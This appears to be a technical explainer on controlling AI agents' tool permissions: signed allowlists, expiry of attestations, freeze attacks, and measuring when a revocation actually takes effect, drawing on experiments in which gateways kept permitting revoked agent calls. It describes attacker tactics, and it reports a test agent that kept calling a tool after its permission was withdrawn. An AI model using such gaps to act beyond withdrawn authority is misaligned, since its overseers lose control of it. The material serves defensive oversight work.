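An agent can pass on some or all of its own permissions, but no others. Delegation also can't raise a spending limit or lower a required level of service. Under version 17, for example, the invoice agent could let the second agent read the ledger without letting it read mail, but it couldn't grant `export_ledger`, which it didn't have.

Wildcards weaken this protection. The entry `mcp:ledger.*` covers every tool that the ledger's server advertises, so if the server's owner adds a tool, both agents can use it. Every link still satisfies the rule, because the two sets of permissions grow together. The company should list each tool by name instead.

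When version 18 of the allowlist replaces version 17, the gateway must reject envelopes with the old digest, and the company has to issue new ones. Every delegated statement must carry the same digest as the envelope, so the second agent's permissions lapse too. If a gateway loses contact with the company's registry, it may continue with stored data, but it must mark its receipts as "degraded" so that an auditor can see which decisions may have relied on outdated information.

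The draft's pseudo-code doesn't fully implement these rules. It checks that the digests in a chain match one another, but not that they match the current policy, so a chain that consistently used version 17 would still pass. It also lets a link set any spending budget if the previous link omitted one. A programmer would have to add both checks.

Michalak's draft was an individual submission to the IETF, not a standard, and it expired in October 2026. Other proposals have the same narrowing rule. IETF's *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (2026) requires the verifier to check every link in the delegation chain. Another IETF draft lets an agent create a narrower token for a second agent offline and a gateway verify it without contacting the issuer. However, a gateway that relies only on the token won't detect that version 18 exists.

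aflock, a project still at the specification stage, computes an agent's identity from its model, environment, tools, policy digest and parent agent. A move to version 18 would therefore give the invoice agent a new identity. The second agent's identity would change as well, because it includes its parent's.

### What a transparency log adds

Even with version numbers, the keyholders could sign two different lists numbered 18 and show the auditor only the stricter one. An append-only transparency log, like Sigstore's, can expose this if the gateways require proof that each list is in the log, because the auditor can then find both lists there.

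This use of a log for allowlists is an inference from AgentROA, whose optional log holds receipts for individual decisions. The gateway submits each receipt to the log before forwarding a permitted call, and the log adds its own signature. Michalak claims that anyone with the log's public key can then verify the receipt without trusting the gateway's operator. But as with Farley's receipts, the operator could still submit false receipts or leave some out.

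A public log would let any outsider check for a second version 18, but publishing the lists would reveal to attackers which services the agents use. The company could instead combine each list with a random value, publish a digest of the two together, and give the list and the value to the auditor. Without the random value, someone could guess likely lists and compare their digests with the published one. An internal log keeps everything private but, like Metere's, needs an outsider to hold a recent digest.

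### Emergency changes

Suppose the officer learns at 2 a.m. that an attacker has taken over `packages.example`, and the other keyholders are asleep. If every list needs two signatures, she can't remove the host. The company could give her an emergency key that needs no second signature, and set the gateways to accept a list signed with that key only if the list permits nothing beyond the current one. Someone who stole the key could stop the agent from working but couldn't expand what it may use.

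The other keyholders can review the change in the morning. Goujon similarly proposes making emergency restrictions with controls that the signed policy already provides, then putting them through the normal process. He also proposes an emergency stop outside the authorization system, which would still work if that system were at fault.

Additions shouldn't have a similar shortcut, because an attacker can invent an emergency. For example, an attacker posing as the mail provider might claim that its server has moved and that the company must permit a new address at once. If the company sometimes needs urgent additions, it can keep a second keyholder on call.

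### Undoing a bad revision

Suppose version 18 is fully active when the officer discovers that `export_ledger` includes suppliers' bank details. She can't simply reinstate version 17, because the gateways have accepted version 18 and will refuse a lower number. If she lowered their minimum to 17, an attacker could replay version 17. Reinstating it would also restore `packages.example`, which she removed for a good reason.

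She should issue version 19 with exactly the entries that versions 17 and 18 share. This only removes an entry from version 18, so she can sign it with the emergency key. If the mistake had been removing `packages.example`, version 19 would have to add it back, and the change would need two signatures and a normal review.

Goujon has a similar rule. To undo a faulty version, the company always republishes the earlier content under a new version number and revokes any permissions it issued under the faulty one. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) applies the same principle to stored data in cloud applications. Authorized users can return to earlier data, but the hardware counter that protects against unauthorized rollback only increases.

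When an upgrade to an agent's capability fails, the system in *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) restores the previously active version. This recovers working software quickly, but rolling back an allowlist the same way could restore permissions the company had withdrawn. *Always-On Agents* warns of this danger and finds that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed provide any rollback mechanism.

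Version 19 stops further exports but can't recover files the agent has already created. The officer should search the gateways' logs for every call to `export_ledger` under version 18 and find out where each file went.

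## How long should an attestation remain valid?

Version 19 protects the invoice company only after the company's gateways receive it. An attacker who controls the network can mount a freeze attack by blocking the download, and the gateways will keep enforcing version 18, including `export_ledger`. Version 18 still passes a gateway's checks because its signatures are valid and its version number is the highest the gateway has received.

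To limit how long this can last, the company has to make approvals lapse unless someone renews them. *Provable Authority* (2026), which describes a protocol from the vendor ChainIT, explains why an expiry date alone isn't enough. A signature and an expiry date show that a credential is genuine and within its stated period, but not whether anyone has revoked it since. To check that, a verifier needs a live answer or a recent signed statement of the credential's status.

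### What can lose validity

A tool's approval, a runtime's measurement and a signer's key can each lose validity while the other two remain good.

Withdrawing a tool's approval has the narrowest effect. If the officer finds a flaw in `create_draft`, she signs a new list without it, and every other entry remains valid. Any agent that received permission to use the tool from another agent loses it too. She should also look for the same flawed code in other tools, because tools with different digests can share a library.

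A runtime's measurement loses its value when somebody finds a vulnerability in the measured program. Suppose the runtime with measurement M has a bug that lets a specially written hostname pass the host check. The hardware will still produce genuine evidence that the machine runs this runtime with the right list, but that evidence no longer shows that the runtime enforces the list. The company has to build a corrected runtime with a new measurement, and the auditor has to stop accepting M. Otherwise, the company could go back to the faulty runtime and still pass the auditor's check.

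The officer doesn't need to sign the list again, because its entries were correct. But if the bug could have exposed the runtime's memory, the company should replace every key and password the runtime held. The runtime's receipts are also doubtful from the day the company installed the faulty version, which may be months before anyone found the bug.

### When somebody steals a signing key

A stolen key usually does the most damage, because it casts doubt on everything that verifiers accept because of that key. A thief who copies the auditor's key for signing reports on tools can put any date on a forged report, so even reports dated before the theft are suspect. If the auditor recorded his reports in a public log, the company can keep the ones logged before the theft. But to do so it has to know when the theft happened, and it may know only when somebody noticed.

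Recovery takes three steps:

1. The company signs a new trust root that replaces the stolen key, using root keys that the thief doesn't have.
2. The auditor compares each report with his own records and signs the matching ones with his new key. If he re-signed everything with a valid old signature, he would turn the thief's forgeries into genuine reports.
3. The gateways load the new trust root and refuse anything that depends on the old key.

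An allowlist needs two signatures, so a thief with only the officer's key can't forge one, and the current entries are still trustworthy. But if the officer and the head of finance signed the current list, removing the officer's key leaves the list with one valid signature, and a gateway that checks it again will refuse it. The IT manager should review and sign the list before the company removes the key.

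A thief who has the key that signs status statements can keep declaring a withdrawn approval valid until the gateways stop trusting that key. Giving each statement a short lifetime doesn't help, because the thief can sign new ones.

Web certificate authorities, which issue TLS certificates, have to plan for this work. The CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* generally give them 24 hours to revoke a certificate after they get evidence that somebody has compromised its private key. Each authority must also have a plan for revoking certificates in bulk, with deadlines and assigned roles, and test it every year without revoking live certificates. The invoice company could record which approvals depend on which key and use test keys to rehearse a replacement.

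### Five ways to end an approval

| Method | What the gateway checks | Effect if an attacker blocks updates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | the date in the signed text | the approval lasts until that date | an early withdrawal doesn't reach the gateway |
| Very short lifetime | the same, but with new copies every few minutes or hours | the approval soon lapses | a signing key has to stay online |
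| Revocation list | a signed list of everything withdrawn | the old list works until it expires | each gateway downloads the whole list |
| Online status query | a signed answer about one item | a stored answer works until it expires | the status service learns what each gateway uses |
| Fresh challenge | a signed answer that includes the gateway's random value | the gateway gets no answer it can accept | every check needs a reply |

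A revocation list needs its own expiry date, or an attacker could keep supplying an old list that omits later revocations. The web's rules forbid removing an entry before the revoked certificate's expiry date, because the certificate would then appear valid again. By the same reasoning, a revoked approval with no expiry date needs a permanent entry, so the list keeps growing as such approvals are revoked.

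An online query can return an old answer. On the web, these queries use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), and the CA/Browser Forum requires OCSP answers for website certificates to be valid for between eight hours and ten days. A query may include a random value to prove that the answer is new, but certificate authorities don't have to support this. An attacker who saved a favourable answer just before a revocation might therefore be able to replay it for up to ten days.

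A fresh challenge prevents replay, but the gateway has to send it to a service that has up-to-date information about the approval. The mail server can prove that it holds its private key now, but it has no record of whether the officer withdrew her approval an hour ago. The gateway should instead challenge a status service that receives her withdrawals.

The company can combine these methods. The officer and another keyholder sign the list with offline keys, and every few minutes a status service signs a short statement that the list is still current, much as TUF's timestamp role does.

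### What web certificates show

The web has moved towards short certificate lifetimes and away from online status queries. Let's Encrypt, a major certificate authority, switched off its OCSP service, which answered such queries, on 6 August 2025 and now publishes only revocation lists. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. When a browser asked about a certificate, the authority learned which site someone at the browser's network address was visiting. The service was also expensive to run, handling about 340 billion queries a month at its peak earlier that year.

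A website could keep status checks without the privacy problem by fetching its own signed status and sending it to visitors with its certificate. The certificate could include an instruction for browsers to require that status. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP* reports that only a very small percentage of its subscribers requested certificates with this instruction, and Let's Encrypt stopped issuing them in 2025.

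Let's Encrypt now also offers certificates that last 160 hours, just under a week. In *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, McPherrin (2026) says revocation is unreliable, so many programs may keep accepting a compromised certificate until it expires, which can take 90 days. The short-lived certificates are optional, and the default lifetime will fall from 90 to 45 days over the next few years.

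The rest of the industry is moving more slowly in the same direction. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) reduces the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five certificate issuers voted for it and five abstained. All four participating browser makers (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) voted for it. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to the schedule in Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*.

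According to the ballot, browsers enforce expiry dates reliably, but revocation works only if several parties act in time. The current rules don't require authorities to revoke certificates that last seven days or less.

The ballot also shortens the time an authority may rely on an earlier check that a customer controls a domain, eventually from 398 days to ten. Without that limit, an authority could issue a new certificate every month based on a check from last year. Automatically renewing an agent's allowlist would be similarly worthless unless the renewal program first checked whether the approval was still valid.

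### Where agents differ

The problems that ended Let's Encrypt's status service mostly don't apply to the invoice company. Two gateways that each check status every five minutes make only 576 queries a day. The company can also run the service itself, so no outsider learns which tools its agent uses. If many companies relied on one outside registry, the privacy problem would return, and a list that each company downloads in full would be better.

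Short lifetimes are harder to adopt for tool approvals than for domain certificates. Software can repeatedly check that a customer controls a domain, but the officer must read a tool's definition and consider how the agent might misuse it before she approves it. Repeating that review every six days would soon lead to approval fatigue. The company should therefore renew the status every few minutes and repeat the review much less often.

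Agents can also do more damage than people can before an approval expires. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) points out that under a time limit, the possible damage grows with an agent's call rate. In 15 minutes, an employee who makes one request a minute could use a withdrawn permission 15 times, while an agent that makes two calls a second could use it 1,800 times. The paper proposes limiting the number of operations instead. If a gateway had to get a new status after every 50 calls, a freeze attack would allow at most 50 more calls, however fast the agent worked.

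A limit on calls isn't enough by itself, because an agent that made one call a day could use a withdrawn tool for 50 days. The company should set a time limit as well. Even with both limits, the first call might leak the bank details.

### Why Attested Tool-Server Admission has no expiry date

Metere's Attested Tool-Server Admission allows an end date on a signer's key but not on the documents signed with it. When the key expires, every document signed with it fails the checks. Until then, or indefinitely if the key has no end date, a document's age does not affect whether it passes.

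Metere leaves document expiry and online revocation of compromised keys to future work without saying why, probably to keep the design simple. A signer uses an offline key once, and the server publishes the result as an ordinary file. If documents expired quickly, the signer would have to get the key out repeatedly and the server's owner would have to publish each new copy. An online revocation service would have to stay available, and the standard would have to specify what a runtime does when the service is down.

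Fixing this would require a new version of the format that includes an expiry field. If a server's owner added the field to the current format, a runtime that followed the rule to ignore unknown fields would ignore it. The signature also wouldn't cover the field, so an attacker could change or delete it.

Metere suggests an OCSP-style service for revoking keys. If an auditor ran one for the public, the auditor would learn which companies relied on its signature and when. Let's Encrypt shut down its own OCSP service because of a similar problem. A signed list of revoked keys would avoid this, and it would be short because there are far fewer signers than websites.

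### The longest exposure

Suppose each status statement from the company's service is valid for 15 minutes, the gateway's clock may be up to 10 seconds slow, and the gateway cuts off any call after 60 seconds. The officer withdraws her approval of `create_draft` at 10:00:00, and an attacker immediately blocks all further updates. In the worst case:

- The service signed its last favourable statement just before 10:00:00, so the statement expires at 10:15:00.
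- The gateway's clock is 10 seconds slow, so it accepts the statement until 10:15:10.
- The agent starts a call at that moment, and the call runs until 10:16:10.

The longest exposure is therefore:

```
status lifetime + clock error + longest permitted call
= 15 min + 10 s + 60 s
= 16 min 10 s
```

This bound depends on four conditions. The 15 minutes must run from the signing time in the signed text. If they ran from when the gateway received the statement, an attacker could extend the exposure by delivering it late. The service must stop signing favourable statements as soon as the officer withdraws her approval. The attacker must not be able to change the gateway's clock, which might be possible if the gateway gets the time from an unauthenticated time service. Cutting off a call must also stop its effects, because a background job that the call started on the server could otherwise cause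 harm after the 60 seconds are over.

The bound also starts only when the officer withdraws the attestation. If an attacker took over the tool a month before she noticed, the total exposure is a month and 16 minutes.

A longer lifetime would increase the exposure but let the agent keep working through longer outages. Suppose a statement lasts 15 minutes and the gateway fetches a newly signed one every five minutes. In the worst case, the service fails just before a fetch, when the gateway's statement has ten minutes left. The agent can therefore work through an outage of up to ten minutes, less a few seconds for clock error and the download, as long as the gateway retries promptly.

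With a fetch every five minutes, other lifetimes would give these results:

| Status lifetime | Longest exposure | Outage always survived |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 7 min 10 s | 1 min |
| 15 minutes | 16 min 10 s | 10 min |
| 1 hour | 1 h 1 min 10 s | 55 min |
| 24 hours | 24 h 1 min 10 s | 23 h 55 min |

None of these bounds hold if the gateway accepts an expired statement whenever it can't get a new one. An attacker who blocks the service then decides how long the old statement works, and `create_draft` could still be available at noon or a week later. A fixed grace period would restore a bound, but it amounts to a longer lifetime. An hour's grace after the 15 minutes would raise the longest exposure to 1 hour, 16 minutes and 10 seconds.

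### Refusing or continuing

When a statement expires, the gateway can't distinguish an ordinary outage from an attack. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) note in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* that no protocol can guarantee that a revocation reaches an unreachable gateway. The company has to decide in advance what the gateway will do. Liu, Yu and Zhang argue that the right choice depends on the application, and suggest that for high-impact work a system might pause new calls, check each one with a live service, or end the affected tasks.

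*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) presents a design for a gateway that enforces signed mandates, each of which states which tools an agent may call, with what arguments and for how long. The person who issued a mandate, or a supervisor, can revoke it by signing a statement that contains its identifier. The gateway keeps a record of these revocations and refuses calls once that record is older than a set limit. If an agent passes some of its authority to another agent, the second mandate can't outlast the first.

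Racioppi doesn't suggest a value for the limit. The system is still being built, and the paper reports no measurements. The planned tests cover the delay per call and the completeness of the logs, among other things, but not how many legitimate calls the gateway would refuse during an outage. A company would need to know this to choose a sensible limit.

The main objection to refusing is that anyone who can block the status service can stop the agent. The company can make this harder by publishing status statements on several servers. It should also alert someone at the first missed fetch. With the 15-minute lifetime, that person has about ten minutes to find the cause before calls start to fail.

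For the invoice agent, refusing is the better default. If it stops for an hour, employees can process urgent invoices by hand, but nobody can take back a mailbox's contents once a stranger has them. The choice is less clear for an agent that controls the cooling in a data centre, because stopping it could damage the machines. Its operator might permit a few emergency actions without current status, knowing that an attacker could keep those actions available indefinitely.

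### Reading and irreversible actions

The gateway doesn't have to apply one limit to every call. *Provable Authority* sets a maximum age for each piece of evidence according to the risk of the transaction and the type of evidence, among other factors. It checks the age when somebody is about to rely on the evidence, such as at the start of a payment. The invoice company might use these limits, supposing that it runs the ledger itself and later adds a tool for payments:

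| Action | Oldest status accepted | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Read the company's own ledger | 1 hour | 1 h 1 min 10 s |
| Search mail or create a draft | 15 minutes | 16 min 10 s |
| Make a payment | a fresh challenge, answered within 2 seconds | 1 min 2 s |

The last row has no clock error because the gateway measures the two seconds from when it sends the random value. If the service doesn't answer in time, the payment waits.

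The officer should set each limit according to what an attacker could do with the tool, whether or not it only reads. Allowing all reading during an outage and blocking everything else would be simpler, but reading can do harm. If an attacker has taken over the mail server, he learns from each search what the company is looking for, and the results can contain instructions for the model. Writing a draft changes data but does little harm until an employee sends it.

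Mandato offers a possible middle course, because each permission in a mandate specifies whether a matching call runs automatically, needs a person's confirmation or is forbidden. A gateway could be set to ask for confirmation when the status is slightly too old, although Racioppi doesn't propose this. It would help only if the person asked could find out whether the approval still stood, for instance by phoning the officer, because the proposed call alone doesn't show whether the approval has been withdrawn.

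## When has a revocation taken effect?

An expiry date limits how long a withdrawn approval can last, but the security officer can't tell from it whether a particular withdrawal has taken effect. Suppose a company revokes an agent's permission to write files. Its identity server sends a signed notice to two receivers, each of which passes notices on to its own four gateways. Both receivers confirm that they have the notice, so the server logs two successful deliveries. But the second receiver has lost its connection to its gateways, and those four still permit the agent's calls.

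Liu, Yu and Zhang built this arrangement and measured what the calls could still do. They also propose a scale for how far a revocation has progressed.

### Six stages

| Stage | What has happened | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| C0, issuer commit | the issuer has recorded the revocation | the issuer |
| C1, queueing | the sender has stored a signed notice for delivery | the sender |
| C2, transport acknowledgement | a receiver has replied that the notice arrived | the sender's log |
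| C3, storage | a receiver has verified the notice and saved it | the receiver |
| C4, enforcement | every gateway has installed the refusal and issued a receipt | the gateways |
| C5, no further effects | no revoked action has taken effect through any gateway during a stated period | the services that the calls would have changed |

A revocation is complete only if this condition holds:

```
C0 AND, for every gateway g: C4(g) AND C5(g, W)
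```

W, the observation window, is the period stated in C5. The condition leaves out C1 to C3 because they only record the notice's progress towards the gateways.

C4 and C5 guard against different mistakes. A gateway with a bug could issue a receipt and still let calls through, so the evidence for C5 has to come from somewhere other than the gateway. But when the agent happens to make no calls, none can take effect, even if the gateway never received the notice.

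### Why evidence up to C3 is not enough

Two revocations can have identical records from C0 to C3 but different outcomes. In the first, every gateway installs the refusal and blocks the agent's next call. In the second, one receiver fails to pass on the notice, and a gateway permits the call. An observer who sees only the records up to C3 cannot tell these cases apart, so must give the same answer for both. Answering "complete" would be wrong in the second case, and answering "not complete" would mean the observer could never confirm a success.

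Better evidence of delivery doesn't help, because the failure happens after delivery. The observer needs evidence from C4 and C5, or an extra assumption about the gateways, such as that they refuse calls once their status statements expire. With the limits worked out for `create_draft`, the officer could then infer after 16 minutes and 10 seconds that the calls had stopped, but only if she trusts every gateway to follow the rule.

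### The main experiment

Liu, Yu and Zhang used 16 rented machines in one AWS region. Eight were gateways, and two were receivers that each served four gateways. The other six ran Keycloak (an open-source identity server), its database, a file service, a database service, a program that made the agent's calls, and a controller that caused the fault.

In each phase of the experiment, the program logged out a session at Keycloak, which revoked the permission. It waited for the gateways to reach the expected state and then sent 225 calls. Any call that got through wrote a file or a database row. The researchers counted these writes at the two services instead of relying on the gateways' replies. They took the list of calls from MCPMark, a benchmark for agents that use MCP tools. They had not kept the original arguments, so each call wrote a harmless substitute.

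The researchers ran 30 blocks, each consisting of normal delivery, the fault and a recovery. Half the blocks began with normal delivery and half with the fault. The controller created the fault by adding a firewall rule on the second receiver that blocked only the receiver's traffic to the gateways' control ports. Keycloak could still reach the receiver, and the calls could still reach the gateways.

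| Phase | Second receiver has acknowledged and stored the notice | Receipts from its four gateways | Calls that took effect in each block | Total over 30 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | yes | 4 | 0 of 225 | 0 of 6,750 |
| Onward path cut | yes | 0 | 112 of 225 | 3,360 of 6,750 |
| Recovery | yes | 4 | 0 of 225 | 0 of 6,750 |

A repeat of all 30 blocks on a second set of 16 machines gave the same counts. The first receiver's gateways refused every call throughout, and the recovery phase shows that the fault had not permanently damaged the others.

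The figure of 112 calls, or 49.78%, follows from the set-up, because the researchers assigned calls to the eight gateways in rotation and knew in advance that 112 would go to the four gateways served by the second receiver. If that receiver had served six gateways, the same fault would have let through about 75% of the calls. The 60 identical results show that the system behaves consistently when this fault occurs, but they don't measure how often it occurs in practice.

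The zeros for normal delivery also don't cover calls that might get through while a notice is on its way, because the program waited for the gateways before sending any calls.

In a smaller replication on one machine, the researchers used the policy engine OPA to make the decisions instead. One copy of OPA checked file calls and another checked database calls. When the researchers cut the update path to the file copy after the receiver had stored the notice, all 112 file calls took effect, while the database copy refused all 113 database calls. The gap is therefore not limited to the gateway code that the researchers wrote themselves.

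### A test with a live agent

Replayed calls can't show how an agent behaves after it loses a permission. Liu, Yu and Zhang therefore ran MCPMark's unmodified agent, with GPT-4.1 mini as its model, on ten file and database tasks. The agent attempted each task twice under each of three conditions: no revocation, revocation with normal enforcement, and revocation with the onward path cut. In the two revocation conditions, they revoked the permission after the agent's first tool call finished but before the agent received the result.

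With normal enforcement, the agent made 31 later calls in 17 of the 20 runs. The gateways refused all of them, and nothing changed. In the other three runs, the agent stopped after its first call, so those runs didn't test the gateways. With the path cut, the agent made 344 later calls in 18 of the 20 runs. All of them got through, and they made 145 changes to files and databases.

The gap between 31 and 344 arose partly because the agent soon gave up after a refusal but made further calls after a successful one. Enforcement can therefore prevent more calls than a log of refusals records.

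The test used one model, and only 4 of the 60 runs completed their task, so the number of changes does not reliably indicate how much damage a capable agent would do. The test does show that an agent mid-task will keep using a permission that somebody has tried to withdraw.

### Two predictions that failed

The researchers also missed the targets they set themselves in two other studies. In the first, they simulated ten ways of distributing revocations to 1,000 gateways and counted stale calls, which are calls that a gateway permitted after the revocation. They capped messages at 8.1 per gateway. In the design they favoured, the sender notifies gateways directly, and gateways that miss a notice can recover it from other gateways or a readable log. In the main alternative, gateways regularly check a signed log.

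| Notices suppressed | Design | Stale calls per gateway | Messages per gateway | Within the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | notices with repair | 0.877 | 8.001 | yes |
| 20% | checking a log | 50.549 | 6.001 | yes |
| 50% | notices with repair | 1.663 | 9.501 | no |
| 50% | checking a log | 50.549 | 6.001 | yes |

The favoured design failed at 50% suppression because it exceeded the cap on messages, although it still permitted about one-thirtieth as many stale calls. The researchers chose the cap themselves, and a company with two gateways would readily accept a few extra messages. A design that relied on a 60-second expiry and sent no notices also failed, because the study required positive evidence of each revocation and an expiry produces none.

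The second prediction was that a risk-aware schedule would reduce two measures of harm by at least 30% compared with a uniform one. On records of 204 benchmark runs, containing 3,436 tool calls, both measures were slightly worse than with the uniform schedule, though the differences could be due to chance.

### What a completion verdict covers

To apply the scale, Liu, Yu and Zhang wrote a monitor that collects the evidence. The operator first fixes the gateways, the expected calls and the observation window, and can't change them afterwards. The monitor can report that the revocation is complete within those bounds, that some gateways have not enforced it, that evidence of effects is missing, or that a violation has occurred. A violation stays on record even if the missing receipt arrives later.

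The researchers compared the monitor with two simpler rules in eight test cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. The first rule treated a revocation as complete once the receivers had stored it, and wrongly accepted the other seven cases. The second required a receipt from every gateway and wrongly accepted five, including three in which calls had got through. The monitor made no mistakes. The researchers designed the cases to expose such errors, so the counts illustrate what each rule misses but don't predict how often it would fail in use.

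Even a correct verdict of "complete" covers only the gateways on the operator's list, so a forgotten gateway could still permit calls. The verdict also applies only to the window, so it remains accurate for that period even if an engineer restores an old configuration an hour later. The monitor accepts the operator's evidence for C0 to C2 without checking it independently.

### What existing standards confirm

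*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes the standard way for a program to ask the authorization server, which issues OAuth tokens, to invalidate one of the program's tokens. The server replies with HTTP status code 200 if it has revoked the token. It sends the same code if the submitted token was invalid, so a program that accidentally submits half a token gets a success reply while the real token still works.

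A 200 reply is therefore evidence of C0 at most. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that the revocation may reach some servers later than others, and they forbid the program to use the token after receiving the reply. That rule restrains an honest program but doesn't stop a thief who has a copy of the token.

How soon the calls stop depends on the type of token. Some tokens are references that the receiving service has to check with the authorization server on every call, so revoking one stops the next call. Other tokens are self-contained, and a service can check them without contacting the authorization server. If the invoice agent's mail token is self-contained, the mail server may accept it until it expires, unless the authorization server can notify the mail server of the revocation.

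*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a broader request that lets an outside party, such as a company's incident-response software, ask an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens. The server replies with the code 204 once it has accepted the request and begun the work. It must revoke the long-lived refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens, but it doesn't have to revoke the access tokens themselves. A 204 reply therefore doesn't establish that the server has finished even C0.

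The server may send a completion notice after it has revoked all the tokens and started requiring the user to log in again. The notice is good evidence of C0, but it doesn't include receipts from gateways or observations of effects. The proposal is also poorly suited to removing a single permission, because it would cut off everything the agent does under that account. Parecki's draft was an individual Internet-Draft with no formal standing, and the IETF's record shows that it expired in August 2026.

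The Shared Signals Framework carries notices between organizations or systems (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025, *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0*). The notices can follow a companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which includes an event for a revoked session (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*). Under the profile, receivers "can attenuate access" in response to such events. The framework lets each deployment decide whether a notice is only information or an order that the receiver must enforce.

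*Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, by Backman, Jones and colleagues, specifies one way the framework can deliver notices. The receiver checks the notice, saves it and replies with the code 202. It should reply immediately and do any further processing afterwards. A 202 reply therefore confirms C2, and also C3 if the receiver follows the standard, but the sender normally gets it before the receiver has notified any gateway. In the main experiment, the second receiver sent this reply in every block.

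After that reply, the receiver can't rely on the sender to transmit the notice again. The framework also lets receivers fetch notices themselves. Liu, Yu and Zhang tested this separately, and once a receiver had fetched and applied a notice, its gateway refused all 225 calls. But fetching doesn't help with a notice that the receiver has already acknowledged, because the sender no longer has it pending. The researchers say a repair needs a trigger that responds to missing gateway receipts, a separate record from which to read the notice, or a sender that keeps each notice pending until every gateway has enforced it.

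A sender can also pause its stream of notices, and it may drop some of the notices it holds during the pause. A receiver can request a test message to check that a stream works. If the message arrives and the receiver acknowledges it, both sides know that delivery works, but the test does not check the gateways.

| Signal | What it confirms | Highest stage |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth revocation, code 200 | the server has invalidated the token, or the token was already invalid | C0 |
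| Global Token Revocation, code 204 | the server has begun revoking | short of C0 |
| Global Token Revocation, completion notice | the server has revoked the tokens and requires a new login | C0 |
| Shared Signals push, code 202 | the receiver has checked and saved the notice | C3 |
| Shared Signals test message, acknowledged | delivery works | none for any actual revocation |

None of these signals reaches C4. The framework permits new event types, so a company could define its own Shared Signals event for gateway receipts, but its suppliers would have to support it too.

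### Removing packages.example

Liu, Yu and Zhang revoked permissions that an issuer had delegated to an agent. Removing an allowlist entry, which they didn't test, differs in two ways. First, a revocation notice covers one permission, whereas a revision replaces the whole list, so a gateway's receipt has to identify which list the gateway is enforcing. Second, the invoice company's gateways download the list themselves, with no receiver in between. The same gap can still appear inside a gateway if it saves the new list to disk but keeps enforcing the old one from memory.

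In the 2 a.m. emergency, the officer signs a list without `packages.example` because an attacker has taken over the site. Suppose gateway A starts enforcing the list within minutes. Gateway B saves the list but can't enforce it until it is restarted, which happens at 02:20.

| Time | Event | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | the officer signs the emergency list | C0 |
| 02:01 | the company puts it on the download server | C1 |
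| 02:02 | the server's log shows that both gateways have downloaded it | C2 |
| 02:03 | both gateways have checked and saved it, and A enforces it | C3 |
| 02:11 | the agent sends a request to `packages.example` through B | C3, with a violation |
| 02:20 | B restarts and enforces the list | C4 |

If the officer relied on the download log, she would go back to bed at 02:02 and miss the request at 02:11. B's receipt at 02:20 shows that the gateway now refuses the host, but she still has to find out what the 02:11 request contained.

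The observation window should therefore cover two periods. From 02:00 to 02:20, the officer looks for data that may have left the company. After 02:20, she checks that the refusal works. If she started the window at the last receipt, she would get a clean result and overlook the leak.

An upload that began before 02:00 could also continue after both gateways have the new list. A proxy usually checks the hostname when a program opens a connection, and data can then flow until the connection closes. The gateways should close existing connections to any host that is not on the new list.

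At that hour the agent may not try to contact `packages.example`. An empty log would then be no better evidence than the three benchmark runs in which the agent stopped after its first call. The officer should send her own request to the site through each gateway and confirm that the gateway refuses it. The request should contain nothing sensitive, because a gateway still using the old list would deliver it to the attacker.

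An agent's account and stored password for a host can remain after a company blocks the host. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes ending an agent's active session from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity and permissions. An identity that a company has only revoked may keep its registration and its trusted relationships with other systems. The company should delete any account the invoice agent has at `packages.example` and any stored password for that host. Otherwise they would work again if a later revision restored the host by mistake.

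### Records needed before declaring completion

Before the officer declares that the removal has taken effect, she needs these records:

1. The signed list without `packages.example`, its digest and the time of signing.
2. An inventory of every gateway and every other route to the internet. The company should compile it from the firewall's settings, because a list of the gateways that replied would omit any that didn't.
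3. A signed receipt from each gateway with its identity, the digest of the list it is enforcing and the time it started. An auditor who distrusts the company would want each receipt to come from an attested runtime.
4. The result of a test request through each route in the inventory, made after that route began enforcing the list.
5. The firewall's log of connections to the site's addresses, from the time of signing to the end of the observation window. The gateways' own logs are not independent evidence that they refused the calls.
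6. Evidence that the machines' clocks agree, since otherwise nobody can be sure whether a request came before or after the refusal. In the main experiment, all 16 clocks had to stay within 10 milliseconds.
7. A list of every request that got through after the signing. A later receipt must not erase it.

If a gateway's receipt doesn't arrive, the officer can't tell whether the gateway is enforcing the new list or never loaded it. She should have the firewall cut that gateway off from the internet until somebody checks it. The firewall's record of the block and a failed test request through the gateway can then replace the missing receipt.
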